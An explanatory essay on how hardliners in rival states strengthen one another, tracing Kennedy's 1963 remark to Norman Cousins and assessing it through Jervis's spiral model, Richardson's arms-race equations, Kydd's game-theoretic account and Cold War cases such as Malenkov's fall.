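# How hardliners in rival states strengthen one another, and the spiral model

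## What does it mean to say that hardliners in rival states feed on one another?

A hardliner, or hawk, is someone in or near power who favours threats, arms or force over concessions towards a rival state. A moderate, or dove, is someone similarly placed who favours restraint or negotiation, at least if the rival reciprocates. Hardliners in two rival states are enemies, but they can help each other. A threat from one state gives hardliners in the other something to cite when they ask for money, votes or a tougher policy. If they get the tougher policy, hardliners in the first state can cite that. Observers have made this claim about the United States and the Soviet Union, Israel and Iran, India and Pakistan and, more recently, the United States and China in their competition over artificial intelligence. The idea is related to the spiral model, the political scientist Robert Jervis's account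 of how states that mainly want security come to read each other's defensive moves as aggression.

In the spring of 1963, President John F. Kennedy told Norman Cousins, the editor of *Saturday Review*, that hard-liners in the United States and the Soviet Union "feed on one another", with "each using the actions of the other to justify its own position". Cousins, who had just come back from visiting the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, recounts the conversation in *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972). By his account, Kennedy found it ironic that he and Khrushchev held "approximately the same political positions inside our governments". Kennedy said that Khrushchev wanted to prevent a nuclear war but that his "hard-line crowd" saw every move in that direction as appeasement, and that he had similar problems at home.

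Many readers will know the remark from Arthur Schlesinger's *Foreword* (1999) to *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis. Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in the Kennedy White House, ends the quotation at "feed on one another". He leaves out President Kennedy's explanation of how this happens, and also the complaint just before it that the lack of progress towards agreements was strengthening the hard-liners on both sides. So in Kennedy's version, stalled negotiations could help hard-liners, just as threats could.

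The wording of the quotation depends on Cousins, and at least eight years passed between the conversation and its appearance in print. In *The Improbable Triumvirate: Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John* (1971), a magazine article published a year before the book, he explained that he had not written about the episode earlier because much of it was confidential. Two official records confirm that he was a go-between, though neither bears on the remark itself. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* of the *Saturday Review*, Dean Rusk recorded what Cousins told him about a first meeting with Khrushchev in December 1962. In the National Security Archive's *Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk, National Security Advisor, McGeorge Bundy* and others (1963), a transcript from a White House tape of 5 April, Robert Kennedy describes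 a talk with the Soviet ambassador that began with Cousins's wish to see Khrushchev again.

The Soviet side of the comparison has another weakness. Kennedy was replying to Cousins, who had just told him about the pressure on Khrushchev to take a hard line. But when an interviewer later asked about that pressure in *Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), Cousins said he had "no direct information" about Khrushchev's position with the party leadership. Kennedy knew his own hardliners at first hand, but what Cousins told him about Khrushchev's came largely from Khrushchev and people close to him.

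### Security, greed and the missiles in Cuba

The missile crisis of October 1962, still recent when the two men talked, illustrates the terms. Khrushchev's military advisers were hardliners, if his own description is fair. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1977), he told Cousins that he had asked them whether holding fast would avoid the deaths of five hundred million people, and that they looked at him as if he were mad or a traitor. Kennedy acted as a moderate in June 1963, when he pledged not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

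In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe. In December 1962 Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that he had armed Cuba because the Americans were planning to invade it. Washington saw the missiles he sent to protect an ally as a threat it could not accept. Kennedy assured Cousins that he had never intended to invade, though he admitted that some people had advocated it. The Soviet fear had some basis, since the United States had also backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

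A security seeker is a state that would expand only to be safe, while a greedy state wants expansion for its own sake. Khrushchev portrayed the Soviet Union as a security seeker in his speech about Cuba. Kennedy portrayed it as greedy in his *American University Commencement* address (1963), where he put the main blame for world tension on the Communist drive to impose a system on others. He also quoted a Soviet book on military strategy that described the United States as the greedy state, bent on world domination. A state can also be both greedy and insecure, which makes it very hard to choose a policy towards it. Charles Glaser, in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that analysts often overlook how a military policy affects the adversary's basic goals and its view of the defender's resolve. These effects depend on the type of adversary, and analysts who ignore them recommend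 the wrong policy.

### The four links of the loop

Kennedy's remark summarizes a chain of events. For two rivals, A and B, the chain has four links, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Hardliners in A threaten B or act against it.** The evidence is a dated statement or act by a person or faction one can name, which people in B were in a position to notice.
2. **Hardliners in B cite this and gain office, money or the argument.** Speeches, budget requests, campaign material and minutes of meetings can show the citing. Votes, appointments, appropriations and decisions can show the gain.
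3. **B's policy or language hardens.** Here one looks for a change in spending, deployments, doctrine or official statements that comes after the hardliners' gain and follows what they had asked for.
4. **Hardliners in A cite the hardening and gain in their turn.** The evidence is of the same kind as for B's hardliners, with one more condition: they must be citing something that B would not have done anyway.

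If that last condition fails, there is influence in one direction and no loop.

It is easy to find hardliners citing their rivals, but hard to show that they gain from it. Khrushchev complained to Cousins that his generals were always bringing him "horror stories" that the Americans were ahead in some weapon and that the country would be in danger unless the generals got more money. When Cousins repeated this in Washington, Kennedy said that his generals told him the same thing. The anecdote shows two military establishments using each other, but not whether either got the money. And if generals make the same appeal every year, the appeal cannot by itself explain why a budget jumps in one year and stays flat in another. To show a gain, a researcher has to know how strong the hardliners were beforehand. John Vasquez discusses this initial balance between hardliners and their opponents in *The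 War Puzzle Revisited*, in his chapter on the domestic conditions for wars between rivals.

Quoting a rival state's threats or accusations does not always help hardliners. Kennedy read out the Soviet accusations at American University to warn Americans against "the same trap", a distorted and desperate view of the other side. A count of how often politicians in one country quote threats from the other would wrongly treat that speech as helping hardliners.

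Leaders' testimony also needs care, because a leader can gain by pointing to the hardliners behind him. In January 1962 Kennedy received Khrushchev's son-in-law, who edited the newspaper *Izvestia*. According to *Alexei Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington* (1962), a secret report to the Soviet party leadership, Kennedy said that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, grew more insistent as relations over Berlin grew more complicated. Kennedy added that he was restraining Adenauer for the time being and had enough arguments for refusing him atomic weapons. He later made nearly the same argument to Cousins. Adzhubei took it as a calculated attempt to intimidate the Soviet side, not as a confidence from a fellow moderate, and reported it to Moscow that way. He may have been wrong, but "deal with me or you will have to deal with them" is useful to say in a negotiation whether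 or not it is true, and Khrushchev had the same reason to say it to an American visitor.

The missile crisis shows how these links can be used to analyze a case. Some Americans had advocated invading Cuba, and Khrushchev cited American invasion plans when he defended his decision to arm the island. This much fits the chain. But Khrushchev, the moderate in Kennedy's remark, sent the missiles, and Cousins thought he followed his own counsel. Cousins's accounts don't mention any Soviet hardliner winning a post or an argument because of the American threat. The historian Peter Kuznick recounts in *Norman Cousins* (2023) that the American military and intelligence agencies pressed Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Even with the missiles as the best evidence they could have cited, they lost the argument in that crisis. The two governments certainly provoked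 each other over Cuba, but on this evidence hardliners' gains at home did not drive the exchange.

The remark Khrushchev attributed to his advisers also fits the loop rather poorly. By his account, they feared that the Chinese or the Albanians would accuse Moscow of weakness. They were worried about rivals within the Communist world, not American hardliners.

Even a complete loop need not escalate without limit. Suppose each side responds to any hardening by the other by hardening half as much. If A hardens by one unit, B hardens by a half, A adds a quarter, B adds an eighth, and so on. A's total hardening levels off at one and a third units. Hostility grows without limit only if the two sides' responses, each measured as a fraction of the other's move, multiply to one or more. Showing all four links therefore establishes that hardliners help one another, but the size of the effect has to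 be shown separately.

### Three things that resemble the loop

Tit-for-tat between governments produces much of the same visible behaviour as hardliners strengthening one another. At American University, Kennedy described a cycle in which "new weapons beget counter-weapons". Two united governments could continue such a cycle for decades without any faction gaining at another's expense. Unlike simple tit-for-tat, the hardliner loop runs through domestic politics, so the same threat should draw a harsher response from a state where it strengthens hardliners than from one where they stay weak.

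Hardliners may also rise in both countries from a shared cause, such as an economic slump or the behaviour of a third state. They would still quote each other freely, but the quotations would not explain their rise. Timing helps to distinguish this from a loop, in which the gains in B should follow events in A and not simply coincide with them. If hardliners are gaining just as fast in countries that have no such rival, the rivalry is probably not the reason.

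Causes outside the rivalry with the United States also shaped Soviet policy in these years. In the summer of 1963, Western diplomats gave the split between Moscow and Beijing as the main reason for Khrushchev's new interest in a test ban, according to Time's *Cold War: The Spirit of Moscow*. The split pushed him towards moderation, but a third state could also push two rivals away from it. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. The last straw was probably his plan to reorganize the party apparatus again, which this time threatened senior officials, according to Time's extract from *Breaking with Moscow*, the memoir of a Soviet diplomat who defected. The extract also mentions the disgrace over Cuba, but not as the probable last straw, so it gives little support to the idea that hardliners brought him down because the Americans had humiliated him.

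Hardliners in two states can strengthen one another without colluding. If they were colluding to keep tensions high, we would expect to find messages, intermediaries or favours, but the loop requires none of these. Its participants can detest each other, have no contact and sincerely want the other side to fail. In 1963 it was the two moderates who had a private channel. Lawrence Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, credits Cousins, who carried their messages, with a critical part in the treaty that followed.

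### The threat may be real

The main alternative explanation is simpler: hardliners gain because the threat is real and they were right about it. An American who moved towards the hardliners' view on 22 October 1962, when Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, had learned something true about Soviet conduct. The news could change that person's mind without a hawkish senator exploiting it. On this account, the rival state's hostility comes from its own aims and would exist even if one's own hardliners had kept quiet, so a government that softened its language to avoid giving foreign hardliners material would only leave itself less prepared.

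People cite real threats as readily as inflated ones, so the citations can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. That requires evidence about the rival that does not come from the hardliners who quote it: what it was building, what its leaders said in private, and whether its plans changed when the other side's conduct did. Archives sometimes provide this evidence, but usually decades later.

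Both explanations can also be true at once. A state may be dangerous, and hardliners on the other side may make it more so. Kennedy seems to have thought something like this. In his address at American University, he described a vicious cycle for which both sides were responsible, but he named the Communist drive to impose its system on others as the primary cause of tension. He also called American weapons "nonprovocative", which is not how the Soviet generals would have described them.

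The two explanations predict different responses to restraint. If hardliners depend on each other's actions, a conciliatory step by one government should leave hardliners in the other with less to cite. If the rival is simply greedy, it should accept the concession and ask for more. Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests was a small trial of these predictions, and the two governments signed a limited test ban treaty within two months. The treaty somewhat supports the idea that hardliners strengthen one another, but the diplomats who attributed Khrushchev's change of course to his quarrel with China would also have expected a treaty.

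## How does Jervis's spiral model work, and when does it mislead?

In the 1960s, Western scholars who expected restraint to calm the Soviet Union argued with others who expected it to invite further demands. Robert Jervis set out the reasoning of both camps in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, which is opposed to the spiral model, conflict comes because an aggressor takes concessions for weakness. A policy that keeps the peace in a rivalry that fits one model can cause a war in a rivalry that fits the other.

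### From anarchy to alarm

The spiral model starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates the problem this creates with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and all of them prefer stag to rabbit. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. The hunters may therefore fail to catch the stag even though they all want it, because a hunter who doubts the others does best to chase the rabbit. If he voices his doubts, the others begin to doubt him. For states, the stag represents mutual disarmament, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed while others are armed.

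Governments are in a harder position than the hunters because a leader who is content with the status quo can't bind his successors, so even a rival whose present intentions are peaceful may become dangerous later. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum assessed what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

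When governments arm, they alarm their neighbours. Unlike bars on a window, which only keep burglars out, ships that protect one country's trade can also cut off another's. Before the First World War, Britain objected that Germany's new fleet could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer the country, whereas for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls the British position "half correct". Germany did intend its navy as an instrument against Britain, but in any quarrel the Royal Navy could seize German colonies and trade. The Germans knew this well, and the British often overlooked it.

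Nothing so far requires anyone to have made a mistake. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, which adds a failure of understanding. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of lecture notes on Jervis's chapter, describes this failure. Leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks. They think circumstances, above all the rival's behaviour, forced it on them, and they assume the rival knows this. When the rival arms in response, they mistake its fear for malice. They conclude that the rival knows it is in the wrong and is only testing them, so they apply more pressure, believing they were too mild the first time. This can bring two states with minor differences to the edge of war.

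According to the notes, nationalism is another source of the same blindness. Schoolbooks and public speeches flatter the nation to build patriotism. People brought up on them do not know what their country did to its neighbours, so a neighbour's complaint looks to them like a pretext.

### The opposite advice

In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions in the mistaken hope that its rival will behave better. The rival believes its threats produced the concessions, so it makes new threats and demands. When the government finally decides to stand firm and warns the rival, the rival wrongly disbelieves the warning and goes too far.

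The standard example is Munich. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, thought he could satisfy Hitler with a compromise over the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia that Hitler claimed. According to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer on the two models, the negotiations instead convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its allies. Jervis (1988) adds in *War and Misperception* that Hitler still doubted in the summer of 1939 whether Britain would fight, which fits the model's prediction about late warnings.

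Conciliation is safer than threats if the spiral model applies, but firmness is safer than conciliation if the deterrence model applies. The choice matters most in disputes where one policy would help and the other would do harm, since in some disputes either would work and in others both would make things worse.

The 1930s show the danger of conceding to an aggressor more clearly than they show that threats would have restrained Hitler. Jervis writes that the appeasers completely misread him, but also that their critics failed to see that he could not be stopped without a war. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they probably would not have kept the peace, but they would have fought much earlier, when the balance of forces favoured them.

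### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who made major contributions to the mathematics of the weather, had begun to put this kind of feedback into equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later researchers made of them. For two states with arms levels x and y, the equations are:

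dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the speed at which the first state's arms grow. Richardson's defence coefficient, k, measures how strongly the state reacts to each unit of the rival's arms. The constant a stands for the fatigue and expense of keeping up one's own arms, which slow the build-up. The constant g stands for grievance, and is positive if the state is dissatisfied with its rival and negative if it is contented. In the mirror equation, l, b and h are the second state's equivalents of k, a and g.

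Suppose the two states are identical, with a = 1 and g = 1, and always hold equal arms, x. Then each state's arms grow at the rate kx − x + 1, and growth stops when x reaches 1/(1 − k). If each reacts to the other with strength k = 0.5, both settle at 2 units. At k = 0.9 they settle at 10, and at k = 0.99 at 100. At k = 1, the reaction to the rival cancels the fatigue, so the grievance keeps pushing arms up without limit. Above 1, arms grow faster and faster.

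For states that are not identical, an equilibrium is stable if ab is greater than kl. The hardliner loop levels off under the same condition, because the two responses, k/a and l/b, then multiply to less than one.

The equations also allow a race between two states that have no quarrel. Let k = 1.5 and a = 1, as before, but g = −1, so both sides are contented. If each starts with less than 2 units of arms, both disarm. Above 2 units each, their fear of each other's weapons outweighs their goodwill and the race begins. Florida State University's lecture *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* recounts that Richardson thought much of what people blame on aggressive intentions (g) is really only defensiveness (k). Jervis makes much the same claim, without equations, in his spiral model.

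Richardson tested his idea on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases were £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. If the model is right, these increases should lie on a straight line when plotted against total spending, and they very nearly do. The slope implies that k exceeded a by about 0.73 a year, well inside the unstable range. Richardson calculated that goodwill between the alliances could have offset about £195 million of military spending, and in 1909 they were already spending slightly more than that.

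The fit is impressive, but it is to only four points, from a period Richardson knew had ended in war. The data also leave out Britain, so they don't directly cover its naval race with Germany. Smith points out a more fundamental problem, which is that the same exponential curve could come from two states reacting to each other, from arms industries pushing up budgets inside each country, or from both countries reacting to a third. Later researchers who estimated the equations over longer periods found limited evidence of stable reactions between rivals' military spending. India and Pakistan were a better case than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relation seems to have broken down at about the time both tested nuclear weapons.

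A small change in the assumptions also removes the race. If each state reacts to the gap between the rival's arms and its own, rather than to the rival's total, the system is always stable. Richardson rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do happen, though he did not doubt that such rivalry had some effect. He described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and they are best taken as a demonstration that mutual fear can be enough to produce a race.

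### Spirals with and without a mistake

A spiral may continue even when people stop to think. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral and that this hurt research on the subject. He classifies spirals by what drives them.

Some spirals are tragedies, in which both governments understand the situation but neither can get out of it. Each knows that its measures threaten the other and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe.

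Other spirals come from a false belief that threats bring compliance. A government threatens or punishes its rival, expecting it to give way. The rival resists, the government decides the punishment was too light, and it punishes harder. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay. His remedy is to teach leaders that states resist threats more often than they submit.

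A government may also misread its rival's interests and harm them without noticing. In 1950, during the Korean War, American forces advanced towards the Yalu river on the Chinese border. Washington did not realize that China considered it vital to keep them away. A government that makes this mistake will think the other side's hostility is unprovoked and respond with more hostility. For such cases, Van Evera recommends that states study their rivals' perceptions and stop whitewashing their own past conduct. He prefers to reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and to call the tragic ones security-dilemma conflicts.

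Whether hardliners gain from a rivalry depends on which of these cases applies. If the rivalry is a tragedy, moderates will also vote for the weapons, and hardliners need not gain anything. If leaders wrongly believe that threats work, hardliners can use each failed threat to argue for a heavier one. If a government has misread its rival's interests, the rival's anger seems to come from nowhere, and hardliners gain because they had warned of it.

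Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asked whether growing suspicion requires psychological bias. In his formal model of an arms race, each state is either greedy or a security seeker, and neither knows which the other is or how much the other fears it. A security seeker that trusts its rival can refrain from building, but a fearful security seeker or a greedy state may build. A build-up is therefore evidence of greed, though not proof, and even a perfectly rational observer should be more afraid after seeing one.

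Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is greedy. A also believes that greedy states always build, and that security seekers build half the time, out of fear. If B builds, A should raise its estimate to 46 per cent, which is 0.3 divided by the total chance of a build-up (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). A has reasoned correctly and is more frightened. Suppose instead that A can't imagine anyone being afraid of it, and so thinks that security seekers build only one time in ten. The same build-up then raises its estimate to 81 per cent. Kydd's argument explains the rise from 30 to 46 per cent, and the blindness that Jervis described explains the further rise to 81.

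So correcting leaders' psychology would slow a spiral without necessarily stopping it. In Kydd's model, a security seeker can also help reverse a spiral by not building arms, which shows its rival that it isn't greedy. Weak states, and states that would suffer badly from an arms race and a war, are especially likely to do this. The concession has to involve some risk, because a greedy state would also make one that had no military value, and the rival would learn nothing from it. But a very large concession may be too dangerous to make.

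### Why the same evidence suits both models

Good Authority sums up Jervis's answer to whether the spiral or the deterrence model is right as "it depends", specifically on the adversary's intentions. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis had already argued that spiral theorists and supporters of deterrence disagreed because they judged Soviet intentions differently, not because of their values, methods or general views of world politics. The spiral theorists believed the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with the status quo and frightened of the West, but Jervis thought they offered little or no evidence for this.

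A rival's behaviour seldom reveals its motive. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observes that the same hostile acts can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss. If a rival escalates after a threat, one adviser will say that the threat provoked it and another that the threat was too weak. If the rival goes quiet after a concession, it may be satisfied or preparing its next demand. Jervis adds that if conduct alone revealed motives, governments would presumably recognize a security dilemma when they were in one and try to cope with it.

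People who judge a rival correctly have not necessarily reasoned better than those who misjudge it. According to Jervis's 1968 article, Winston Churchill fitted ambiguous news about the Nazis in the 1930s into the view he already held, just as Chamberlain did. He did not examine each Nazi action with an open mind to see whether the appeasers' view could explain it. Jervis compares such men to someone looking at a ball with one eye closed. A golf ball close by and a basketball further off can make the same image on the retina, so it would not be irrational to pick the wrong one.

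The MIT notes suggest asking whether the rival has larger aims than it declares and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. A rival that knows it is an aggressor will assume that others know it too, and will read any concession as weakness. One that believes it is innocent, even wrongly, may be safer to conciliate. Conceding a demand that both sides regard as legitimate also sets a narrower precedent than conceding one that neither does. A strong rival is more likely to think that its threats won the concession. Some concessions, such as territory or resources, make the next demand easier to enforce, and a state that had limited aims may enlarge them once it has the means.

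In 1968 Jervis suggested that governments decide beforehand what evidence would count against their view of a rival, so that such evidence could at least surprise them. He also wanted them to have people argue for the unpopular interpretation, preferably people who believed it. He set a different test for historians. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, the archives should show that leaders on both sides were preoccupied with defence, regretted the conflict, and passed up opportunities to expand unless they thought their security required it.

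Even archives may not settle whether a state's motives were defensive or offensive. The Cuban missile crisis looks like a security dilemma if Khrushchev sent the missiles to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union. But Jervis cites later scholarship indicating that Khrushchev also wanted to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which makes his motive offensive. Jervis says Khrushchev cared so much about Berlin because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and shore up East Germany, which makes the motive defensive again. The answer depends on how far back one traces his reasons. For the First World War, the question has stayed open even longer. Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson argued over Germany's intentions in memoranda for the British government before 1914, and Jervis wrote in 1988 that we still can't be sure whether the view that guided British policy was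 correct.

The spiral model can also mislead a government that correctly judges its adversary's motives to be defensive, because some states are too insecure for any reasonable reassurance to work. Two rivals may each feel safe only with the larger army, for instance, or a revolutionary regime may feel threatened by the existence of states unlike it. Jervis calls the hardest version a "deep" security dilemma, and holds that conciliating such a state would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. In *Introduction*, his opening piece for a roundtable on Jervis's work, Gavin recalls reading Jervis's 2001 article three or four times before he understood that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. When Gavin asked what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, Jervis replied with questions of his own.

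### One state, one mind

The spiral model treats each state largely as a single actor. Richardson's k is one number for a whole country. In Kydd's model a state is greedy or not and fearful or not, with no disagreement inside it. Jervis was aware of this problem. In 1968 he complained that spiral theorists ignored the fact that "states are not individuals", and that psychological findings apply to organizations only with great care. In 1978 he noted that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes it especially hard for contented states to cooperate. But his 1976 book is mostly about how leaders perceive the world. As Casler and Yarhi-Milo recount in the same roundtable, he considered explanations based on domestic politics but gave them less weight. He thought they explained continuity in a state's behaviour better than change, and that the offices people held did not predict their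 positions on Berlin, Korea or Cuba.

This leaves out the part of Kennedy's remark that concerns domestic politics. A state may react more strongly to its rival because its leaders have changed their minds or because different people have won the argument. Jervis's model represents both simply as a stronger reaction, though Glaser later added the second possibility. Kydd mentions in a note that there was such an argument during the Anglo-German race, when Britain's governing Liberal Party had a showdown over how much to spend on the fleet during the naval scare of 1909. If we record only that Germany built ships and Britain built more, we can't tell who won that argument or whether German shipbuilding was the reason they won.

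## How does a foreign threat shift power to hardliners at home?

In Glaser's 1992 revision of the spiral model, one state's military policy can change another state by shifting the balance of power between its factions, even if no leader there changes their mind.

A leader can correctly see that a foreign threat is bluster and still lose an argument over it at home. A private message, such as those Cousins carried, may clear up a misunderstanding between two leaders, but it doesn't stop opponents who are already quoting a public speech against one of them.

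Glaser also traces some exaggerated fear to institutions rather than to leaders' psychology. A state may have nobody outside the armed forces who can check their claims about the enemy. Even where outside experts exist, advocates of a weapon may inflate the danger. Glaser cites a report that American supporters of MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads for separate targets, exaggerated Soviet progress on such weapons to help their case.

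Glaser also corrects what the two models assume about the adversary. The deterrence model assumes a rival that is greedy and secure, and the spiral model assumes one that is insecure and not greedy. Both overlook the state that is both greedy and insecure. Firmness reduces such a state's hope of gain but makes it more insecure, and insecure states compromise less, are more confrontational in crises and have more reason to start a war before they grow weaker. Concessions may calm its fears, but they also encourage its ambitions. One solution is to build defences that are of little use for attack. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy even if a state adopts it alone, but geography and technology do not always allow it.

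Some members of a government may be motivated by greed and others by fear. If the generals want territory and the moderates only want safety, a foreign threat can lead the moderates to support the budget the generals want. If the foreign state makes a concession instead, the generals can claim that their pressure worked.

### Budgets, accusations and bargains

Some institutions depend on having a foreign enemy. Snyder (1988) argues in *The Gorbachev Revolution* that Stalin built a militant party and a centralized arms economy to industrialize quickly under foreign threat. Once they had done that job, these institutions exaggerated the threat to justify their budgets and privileges. Snyder thinks some leaders manipulated foreign policy ideas deliberately, while others probably came to believe what suited them. He also argues that leaders whose ideas suited powerful groups were more likely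 to win power.

In *A Current Assessment of Soviet-American Relations* (1977), the American diplomat George Kennan describes something similar in the United States. Military planners have a professional duty to imagine an opponent with the worst intentions, a "planner's dummy", and treat it as real. Kennan complained that many civilians had accepted the dummy as a description of the Soviet Union.

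An enemy image is also useful to politicians who have no stake in the arms budget. In 1947 President Harry Truman needed large sums from a Republican Congress to support Greece and Turkey and rebuild Western Europe. *Perpetuating the Cold War* (Richter 1992) argues that Truman oversold the Communist threat to get the money, and that this gave his opponents an argument to use against him. When the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Republicans accused the Democrats of losing China. Lyndon Johnson later recalled that he expected losing South Vietnam to hurt him far more than losing China had hurt Truman.

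Hardliners gained from real events as well as from exaggeration. In 1950 Paul Nitze and other American officials called for a massive military build-up in NSC-68, a policy paper that became the basis of American policy after North Korea invaded the South. In the Soviet Union, Stalin tolerated some debate about coexistence with capitalist countries until the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, raised fears that the West would pull Eastern Europe out of his control. He then backed the ideological hardliners, and because he was a dictator, his decision was enough to make the moderates stop arguing their case in public.

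In Richter's account, by 1950 each country had institutions and political careers that depended on the other's hostility. A leader who wanted to conciliate had to prove that the rival would reciprocate rather than exploit him. The rival's leader could seldom provide that proof because he faced the same demand at home.

Politicians also build majorities by logrolling, in which each group backs the others' projects in return for support for its own. Snyder argues that Khrushchev and his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, held their coalitions together this way. Party ideologues got support for revolutions in the Third World, the military and its industries got new weapons, and the educated elite got détente and foreign trade. The combination provoked the West, although no group needed to want all of it. Snyder later applied the argument to other great powers in *Myths of Empire* (1991).

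Such a bargain can trap a leader who wants to spend less. In 1958 Khrushchev hoped to cap the military budget, but several colleagues objected. The ideologist Mikhail Suslov insisted that the Soviet Union keep strengthening its defences until the West gave up the arms race. Snyder thinks Khrushchev used the Berlin crisis to win Western concessions that would show the cuts were safe. Richter adds that the threats over Berlin instead undermined President Dwight Eisenhower's efforts to restrain American defence spending and prepared the way for Kennedy's build-up. Khrushchev then sent missiles to Cuba partly to correct the imbalance. This sequence is close to a complete loop in which hardliners on each side strengthen those on the other, although Khrushchev was trying to escape his own hardliners.

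### Why voters might choose a hawk

Citizens may also prefer a hardliner because they expect him to get more from the rival. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) measures a leader's bias by dividing his share of the gains from war by his share of the wealth at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains against losses as the country as a whole does, while a leader with a bias of 3 gives gains three times as much weight relative to losses.

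In one of their examples, two countries have 100 units of wealth each and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes a further 40 from the loser. An unbiased citizen expects to lose 10, since the possible gain and loss of 40 cancel out, so he would pay up to 10 to avoid fighting. A leader with a bias of 3 counts gains three times over, so he values the chance of victory at 60 (three times half of 40) and his expected losses at 30 (10 plus half of 40). He will fight unless the other country pays him 10, which he values at 30. If it pays, his country gains 10 without a war. With a bias of 4 he would demand 12.5, the other side would refuse, and there would be a war.

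This explains why a country might want a hawk, but not why a hawk in one country would bring a hawk to power in another. When one country chooses first in the example, the second responds with a leader whose bias is 1 or less, and the second country makes the payment. The model does allow an outcome in which each country chooses an extreme hawk because it expects the other to, and they go to war. Jackson and Morelli consider this less reasonable than the other outcomes.

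Citizens' preference for hawks also depends on what a hawk can extract from the other country. If the countries can't make payments or concessions to avoid war, citizens do best with an unbiased leader. If they can, but nobody knows in advance how much a war would yield, a hawk chosen for his bargaining power may demand too much and cause a war. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* (Krainin and Slinkman, 2017) extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, and finds that a country able to select its leader always selects one biased towards war.

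### Malenkov and Dulles, 1953–54

After Stalin died in March 1953, Georgii Malenkov was at first the most influential of his successors. According to Richter, Malenkov proposed that August to shift investment towards consumer goods and settle disputes with the West, arguing that nuclear weapons had made war unlikely. He also argued publicly that relaxing tensions would cause NATO to fall apart. He may have been addressing sceptical colleagues, but the argument would hardly have reassured Western readers of *Pravda*.

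Malenkov had few firm allies in the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, where Khrushchev, Vyacheslav Molotov and two others openly opposed him. He needed evidence that the Americans would respond to conciliation, and he cited Eisenhower's April speech about the chance for peace.

From December, American statements helped his opponents more. In a speech expressing concern about nuclear war, Eisenhower also boasted that the American atomic stockpile was growing daily. In January 1954 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely on "a great capacity to retaliate instantly". The Western allies also refused to give up West German membership of NATO, even in exchange for a reunified Germany. At a conference in Berlin, Molotov took a harder line on Germany. In March another opponent, Nikolai Bulganin, warned against relying on "the humanity of the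 imperialists".

Malenkov tried once more, declaring that a nuclear war would destroy world civilization. In April he retracted this, saying instead that the imperialists were threatening the world with hydrogen bombs and had openly adopted a policy of strength, and he called for stronger Soviet defences. A few days later Khrushchev described Dulles as "drunk with rage and malice". Malenkov lost his post in February 1955. According to Snyder, his critics justified removing him by quoting Stalin on the danger of falling behind under capitalist encirclement.

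Dulles also had to satisfy hardliners at home. The administration depended on Republicans such as Robert Taft, William Knowland and Joseph McCarthy, and the party had promised in its 1952 platform to "roll back" Soviet influence. In private Dulles was more flexible. He said in October 1953 that negotiations could not reduce tensions if the United States expected to gain every advantage from them. His public language kept Republican hardliners on his side, but it also helped Malenkov's opponents in Moscow.

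The first three links of the loop are therefore visible, and the dates fit. It is less clear how much the American statements mattered. Richter thinks they weakened Malenkov and hastened his decline, but concedes that Malenkov's programme was so extreme by Soviet standards that he might have failed whatever Washington did. Snyder gives a domestic reason for the failure. Malenkov hoped for support from the educated middle class, but many of its members worked in the arms industry or owed their comforts to Stalin's regime. Khrushchev himself turned to conciliation after winning the struggle, so he may have attacked Dulles partly as a way to attack Malenkov.

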